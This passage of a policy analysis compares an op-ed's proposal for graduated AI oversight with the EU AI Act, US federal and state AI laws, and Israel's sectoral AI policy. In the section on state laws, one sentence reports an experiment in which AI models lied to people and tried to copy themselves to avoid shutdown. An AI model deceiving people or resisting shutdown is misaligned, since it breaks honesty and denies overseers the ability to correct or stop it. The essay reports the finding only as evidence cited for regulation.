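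ACT, an industry association, had complained that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, and it says the Omnibus addresses several of its concerns. But the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only bought time. She is right that the main duties survive, and the European Parliament presents this as a virtue in *AI Act* (2026), its press release on the vote. Still, quality management makes up most of a startup's compliance costs, so simplifying it could matter a good deal. If the guidelines halved the set-up cost, the firm with a €170,000 product would pay between €126,000 and €194,000 in the first year instead of €222,000 to €359,000, though it would still spend about as much on compliance as on the product.

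One part of the Omnibus could make it harder for newcomers to compete. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use it. The maker of an exempt system can keep selling new copies. A startup that enters the same market in 2028 will have to meet every duty from the first day, even if an established rival with an unchanged product is exempt.

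### How different is his proposal?

Much of what Greenbaum and Gerstein ask for is already in the Act, at least for high-risk systems.

| Their proposal | Matching duty in the Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training standards | Records of where data came from, and checks for bias | No list of prohibited training content |
| Testing before release | Tests against thresholds set in advance | The company chooses the thresholds |
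| Monitoring after release | Performance data, incident reports and possible withdrawal | Companies need to report only serious incidents |

The Act offers some indirect help with synthetic training data. Since 2 December 2026, even generative systems that were on the market before August have had to mark their output as artificial in a way software can detect. Other developers could use these marks to filter AI-written text out of their training data, though rewriting a passage may remove the marks.

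The Act is weaker on independent testing. Of the systems it lists by purpose, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor, and companies certify the rest themselves. The op-ed doesn't specify who should do the testing, but the Vioxx case shows why the developer shouldn't.

The Act deals better with products that several companies build together, which the op-ed does not discuss. If a startup builds a high-risk product on another company's model, that company must agree in writing to give the startup the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable by fines.

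The deepest difference between the Act and graduated oversight is in how they decide which products to treat most strictly, and here graduated oversight is clearly better. The Act sorts products in advance by their intended use, whereas graduated oversight would respond to the harm each product is shown to cause. For example, a legal research tool that invents 12% of its citations has no high-risk duties under the Act when it is used in a lawyer's office, but Greenbaum and Gerstein's regulator would order repairs and could eventually withdraw it.

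The Act has the stronger case when it comes to hiring software. A rejected applicant rarely learns that a program misjudged her, let alone that it misjudges women in general. One reason the Commission gives for the Act is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly. A regulator that waited for proof of harm might wait for years. Duties that apply from the start at least create the records that would reveal the problem.

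The Act does take some account of past harm, since the Commission must consider how much damage a use has already done when deciding whether to add it to the high-risk list. But this process is slow and applies to whole categories of use, so a careful company gets the same new duties as the careless ones that caused the damage.

### Would graduated oversight spare small firms?

Small firms would probably benefit less than Greenbaum and Gerstein hope, because the records and tests required before release would still cost a small firm about as much as a large one.

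Some small firms would be worse off under the op-ed's proposal than under the Act. The startup that sells a research tool to lawyers has no high-risk duties under the Act, but it would have to test its product under the proposal. Those tests would be cheap, but testing a medical chatbot that falls outside the rules on medical devices would cost more. A startup that makes hiring software could gain, since the op-ed's proposal doesn't include a quality management system. That depends on whether the regulator treated hiring as a high-stakes use, and hiring is not among the op-ed's examples.

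Measuring harm also raises a statistical problem for small companies. Suppose a regulator orders fixes whenever more than 2% of a month's checked answers are wrong, and two products both have a true error rate of 1%. One has enough users for the regulator to check 20,000 answers a month, and it will practically never exceed the limit by chance. The other has only 200 answers to check, so it will exceed the limit by chance in about 5% of months and has a nearly even chance of receiving at least one undeserved order in a year. The regulator could avoid this by putting thousands of its own questions to both products, but somebody would have to pay for the larger test, which would cost the same for both firms.

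The fairest solution would be for the public to pay for part of the testing. The EU's sandboxes come close to this, because small firms can normally use them for free and get official guidance while they test. But member states have until 2 August 2027 to open them, so in some countries a startup may have only four months to use one before the first high-risk duties apply.

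## What has he said about the United States and Israel, which have no general AI law?

Greenbaum has said very little about AI rules in the United States or Israel. He has devoted five sentences to the EU AI Act but nothing comparable to either country's rules, and he does not appear to have compared the three systems anywhere, in English or Hebrew. His newspaper columns stopped before President Biden signed his order on AI in October 2023 and Israel adopted its policy of responsible innovation that December. The last column on CTech's list, as it stood in April 2025, is the January 2023 piece on voice cloning.

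The remaining sources are a 2021 column about a New York City bill, some remarks at his institute's events, and what a reader can infer from the op-ed.

### The New York hiring bill

In November 2021 New York's city council voted 38 to 4 for a bill on software that screens job applicants. Employers would have to get the software audited for bias before using it, and tell applicants about it. No federal law covered such software. The White House had proposed a bill of rights for AI a month earlier, and the agency that enforces employment discrimination law had just begun to look at hiring software.

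In *When AI goes too far*, Greenbaum (2021) wrote that the council had "correctly assumed" that many off-the-shelf tools can be biased, even though their makers sell them as a cure for human bias. He gave the example of Amazon, whose hiring system allegedly preferred men because it had learned from CVs that came mostly from men. He thought custom-built tools were not much better, since they learn and reproduce an employer's past preferences. He also cited a 2018 study that found hiring algorithms often give too much weight to particular features of a candidate.

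He agreed with the council about the problem but took no position on its solution. He reported that some critics found the bill too weak and feared that an audit would give legal cover to companies with bad algorithms. Others wanted a human involved whenever AI affects someone's health, housing or career. The column then turns to rankings of law professors, which he thought unfair to scholars who also publish in other fields.

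The critics had a point. The bill became law without the mayor's signature, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law requires an audit but lets employers decide whether it covers their software, which makes the audit close to voluntary. It also meant that nobody outside could tell which of the other 373 employers were breaking the law and which had decided that it didn't apply to them.

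### What the federal government requires

Apart from its remarks on the EU, the op-ed is an American piece. Its court cases, drug regulator and newspaper are all American, but Greenbaum and Gerstein mention no American rule on AI. The closest they come is saying that AI companies "need to disclose little", which was fair for the United States in November 2025.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies training the most powerful AI models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that almost no model then in use exceeded. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) lists the order and the EU AI Act among five early attempts to regulate AI. But the order was not a statute. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and no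 federal disclosure requirement replaced it.

Less than four weeks after the op-ed appeared, Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It was aimed at the states, which had been regulating AI in the absence of a general federal law. According to an article on Mondaq, there were at least 1,200 state AI bills, laws and guidance documents. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so Trump used indirect means. According to DarrowEverett's *AI Executive Order Opens Door to Federal-State Legal Battles*, states with restrictive AI laws may face lawsuits and lose federal funding. Trump also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, AI infrastructure and the states' own purchases.

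*The mirage of AI deregulation* (Nelson, 2026) described the order as one of the most interventionist American approaches to technology in a generation, presented as deregulation. An Irish lawyer quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Paradox’ on AI governance after Trump move* thought it would end the main structural difference between the United States and Europe, where one law covers 27 countries. Both are right that the order would move power to Washington. But for anyone who shares Greenbaum and Gerstein's concerns, how Washington would use that power matters more, and the order put no safety duties on developers.

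In 2026 Trump came close to making AI developers submit their models to the government before release. A draft that he withdrew on 21 May would have required this, according to REVERA's *U.S. Shifts AI Regulatory Approach*, but the order he signed on 2 June made submission voluntary. Developers may give federal agencies 30 days to examine a new model, though mattsbiodefense (2026) pointed out in *Five Things* that the review is classified and covers only cybersecurity. New York University's centre on business and human rights found one thing in the order to build on, a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which a later, compulsory scheme would need.

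Greenbaum does not appear to have commented on any of these orders.

### What the states require

New York, California and Illinois have passed binding laws on the most powerful AI models. The Paypers, a trade news site, described the New York and California laws in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
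|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These laws therefore do not apply to the kind of small startups that Greenbaum and Gerstein worried about in Europe.

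They would also miss nearly all the harm described in the op-ed. California's law is about catastrophes, which it defines as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that invents quotations for a lawyer's brief does far less harm than that. The evidence that supporters use reflects this difference in purpose. Greenbaum and Gerstein cite court filings. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, Gounardes, the New York state senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, cited a laboratory experiment in which AI models, told to pursue a goal at all costs, lied to people and tried to copy themselves when they expected to be shut down.

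A second California law, AB 2013, is closer to their proposal. It took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. A summary is less than the documented provenance they want, but the law made the op-ed's phrase "need to disclose little" less true of the United States within two months of publication.

### Israel's policy

Israel's ministries of innovation and justice published the country's AI policy in December 2023, after more than a year of consultation. In its 2022 opinion, *חוות דעת למשרד המדע בנושא בינה מלאכותית*, the Israel Democracy Institute welcomed the draft as the government's first comprehensive treatment of the subject.

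The policy rules out a horizontal law for the time being. Each regulator decides whether AI creates problems in its own field that existing rules don't cover, and how serious they are. It should act in proportion to the risk and in small steps, and try guidance, standards or self-regulation before it makes binding rules. Six ethical principles, which largely follow those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, are meant to keep the regulators consistent:

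- growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in AI;
- respect for human rights and the public interest;
- equality and the prevention of discrimination;
- transparency, including explanations of how a system reached its result;
- reliability, security and safety;
- accountability.

None of the six is legally binding. A coordinating centre at the innovation ministry advises the regulators and tries to stop them from contradicting each other.

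Israel still had no general AI law in late 2026, but it had taken some narrower steps. The Israel Innovation Authority's *AI National Program* (2025) repeated the aim of encouraging responsible innovation while staying compatible with foreign rules. Amendment 13 to the Privacy Protection Law came into force in August 2025 and gave the authorities what the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande called "unprecedented enforcement powers". It binds AI companies that handle personal data, though it was not written specifically for AI. In December 2025 a team from several ministries and regulators finished its report on AI in finance, the Bank of Israel's *בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי* (2025), which sets out common principles for banking, insurance and investment. Finance was one of the first fields to get such a report, yet it came two years after the policy, which shows how slow the sectoral method can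 be.

### What Greenbaum said at his institute's events

Greenbaum had good opportunities to comment on this policy, because his institute hosted several of the people who wrote it or work under it. He gave the opening address at the institute's AI Summit in spring 2024, a few months after the policy came out. According to Reichman University's summary, *AI Summit* (2024), he compared the fear that AI will make people less intelligent with Socrates' fear that writing would make them forgetful, and he raised the problem of reconciling human values with those of AI systems. The summary contains no opinion from him about Israel's policy.

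He then moderated a panel on how companies should regulate themselves, with speakers from Google, the insurer Lemonade, the defence company Elbit and DiA, which makes software for medical imaging. The Google speaker described the responsibility principles that the company has published since 2018. Nineteen months after the panel, he and Gerstein wrote that responsible stewardship cannot be voluntary. This is not evidence that he changed his mind, because moderating a panel on self-regulation does not mean he supported it. The university's closing call for flexible rules with "self-regulatory mechanisms" was a summary of the conference and may not reflect Greenbaum's own view.

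His institute held two more conferences in December 2024. One, organised with the innovation ministry's centre for AI policy, was called "Responsible AI: Regulation Supporting Innovation". Reichman University's *Responsible AI* (2025) shows him only in photographs, beside the ministry's director general. He interviewed Adam Snukal, an American technology lawyer, at the other conference. Reichman University's *Law, Innovation, and AI* (2025) describes Snukal's call for balanced regulation that encourages innovation while reducing risk.

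The Zvi Meitar Institute says it aims to promote "judicious innovation", which sounds much like the government's slogan. The motto covers the institute's work on every new technology, from genetics to space, and is not a position on whether Israel needs an AI law.

Greenbaum has recommended Israel as a place to develop AI in only one published remark, which concerned intellectual property rather than safety. In September 2022, he advised developers of AI-based space technology who wanted to avoid infringement suits to "maybe consider developing and launching it from Israel."

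### Is Israel right to wait?

The government's first argument is that a law written too early would soon be wrong. The ministries published their draft policy on 30 October 2022, for example, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Danny Horin, the innovation ministry's legal adviser, told the 2024 summit that the policy had to be flexible enough for developments like that. By not having a law, Israel avoided two problems the EU faced after proposing its own in 2021. The EU had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through the legislative process, and it later postponed its high-risk duties because the technical standards weren't ready.

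The other argument is about exports. IAPP's *Proactive caution* explains that the government feared a rigid Israeli law would drift out of step with foreign ones and leave Israeli companies to comply with both. They already have to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Dr Philip Radlanski Featured in Calcalist on How the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act's transparency duties reach even Israeli companies that merely use AI, and European clients have begun to ask their suppliers for documents. White & Case expects some international businesses to apply the strictest country's standard everywhere, which would give Israelis some of the benefit of European rules without an Israeli law.

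But this is an argument for matching foreign rules, and Israel could do that with a law of its own. It also leaves out the people who live in Israel. If a company in Tel Aviv sells the same CV-sorting program to employers in Munich and Haifa, from December 2027 it must test the Munich version for bias, keep records and let a person overrule the program. It has no such duties for the Haifa version. Israeli law forbids discrimination in hiring, but nobody has to keep the records a rejected applicant would need to prove it. Amendment 13 helps her if the company misuses her personal data, but a program can handle that data lawfully and still mark her down for being a woman.

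Reliance on guidance is the weakest part of the policy. Guidance works tolerably well when customers can see a bad result and complain, as when a chatbot quotes the wrong price, but it works badly for hidden harms such as bias in hiring and credit. Some Israeli lawyers want more than guidance. Aviv Gaon, a colleague of Greenbaum's at Reichman, told the 2024 summit that Israel needs a comprehensive AI framework suited to its own conditions.

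It is also not obvious that light regulation has helped Israel's AI industry much. Josef Gedalyahu, who directs AI regulation at the innovation ministry, noted in December 2024 that the country had recently slipped in global rankings. The Innovation Authority blames shortages of academic staff, experts and computing power, along with regulation. כהן (2026), in *לא לפספס גם את הקטר הבא*, a column on Israel's place in generative AI, argued that it would be a mistake to think Israel is at the heart of the revolution, and compared it with Canada and France as well as with the two leaders. France is subject to the EU AI Act. This suggests that the lack of a law is not a decisive advantage, though it doesn't prove that a law would be harmless.

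The sectoral structure seems worth keeping, because a health regulator knows more about medical software than a general AI office would. The preference for soft law is harder to defend when a decision affects somebody's job or loan. Israel could require bias tests and records for those few uses. If it copied the EU's wording, companies that already export to the EU would face almost no extra costs.

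### Would either country satisfy the op-ed?

Greenbaum has not applied the op-ed's argument to the United States or Israel, so any answer is an inference from what he and Gerstein wrote about regulation in general.

American federal policy would fail, because developers are free to refuse the government's safety review.

The state laws would do better because developers cannot opt out of them. California lets each company write its own safety framework but can fine a company that breaks it, so voluntary promises become binding once the company publishes them. This formally answers the objection to voluntary stewardship, but a company can still promise little, and the laws do not cover everyday errors. A regulator of the kind Greenbaum and Gerstein describe would therefore have to be created separately.

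Israel's policy is to regulate AI sector by sector instead of through a single law, and to prefer guidance to binding rules. The op-ed rejects the preference for guidance but does not object to regulating by sector. Its own model, the FDA, is sectoral, since it regulates food, medicines and medical devices but not banks. If Israel's health ministry required every medical chatbot to pass a test before release, it would be following both the government's policy and the op-ed.

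Sectoral regulation could cover two of the three high-stakes uses named in the op-ed. The health ministry could regulate medical advice, and the financial regulators could regulate financial management. Legal research has no obvious regulator. The courts and the bar association can punish an Israeli lawyer who files an invented precedent, but they don't supervise the company whose software generated it. Sectoral regulation always leaves some uses without a regulator, and general chatbots can be put to most of those uses.

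Another paper Greenbaum co-wrote gives some idea of how much self-government he might accept. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI systems that plan and run laboratory experiments. Greenbaum and Gerstein are two of its 14 authors. It proposes requiring developers to be certified before they build such systems, as carmakers are, and researchers to have a licence to use them, as drivers do. These requirements are stricter than anything in American or Israeli AI law, and stricter than the op-ed's proposal, which would let anyone build a system and test it afterwards.

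Yet Tang and colleagues would leave most of the daily supervision to the research institutions themselves, through ethics committees trained in AI safety. Outside monitors would normally see only anonymised figures and would examine only critical incidents in detail. Tang and colleagues also admit that such rules would be hard to enforce across borders, and suggest regional certification bodies. The paper has 14 authors, so nobody can say which of these ideas are Greenbaum's. But if he holds them, he could accept a large role for self-regulation in Israel or the United States, as long as the law required it and outsiders could check it.
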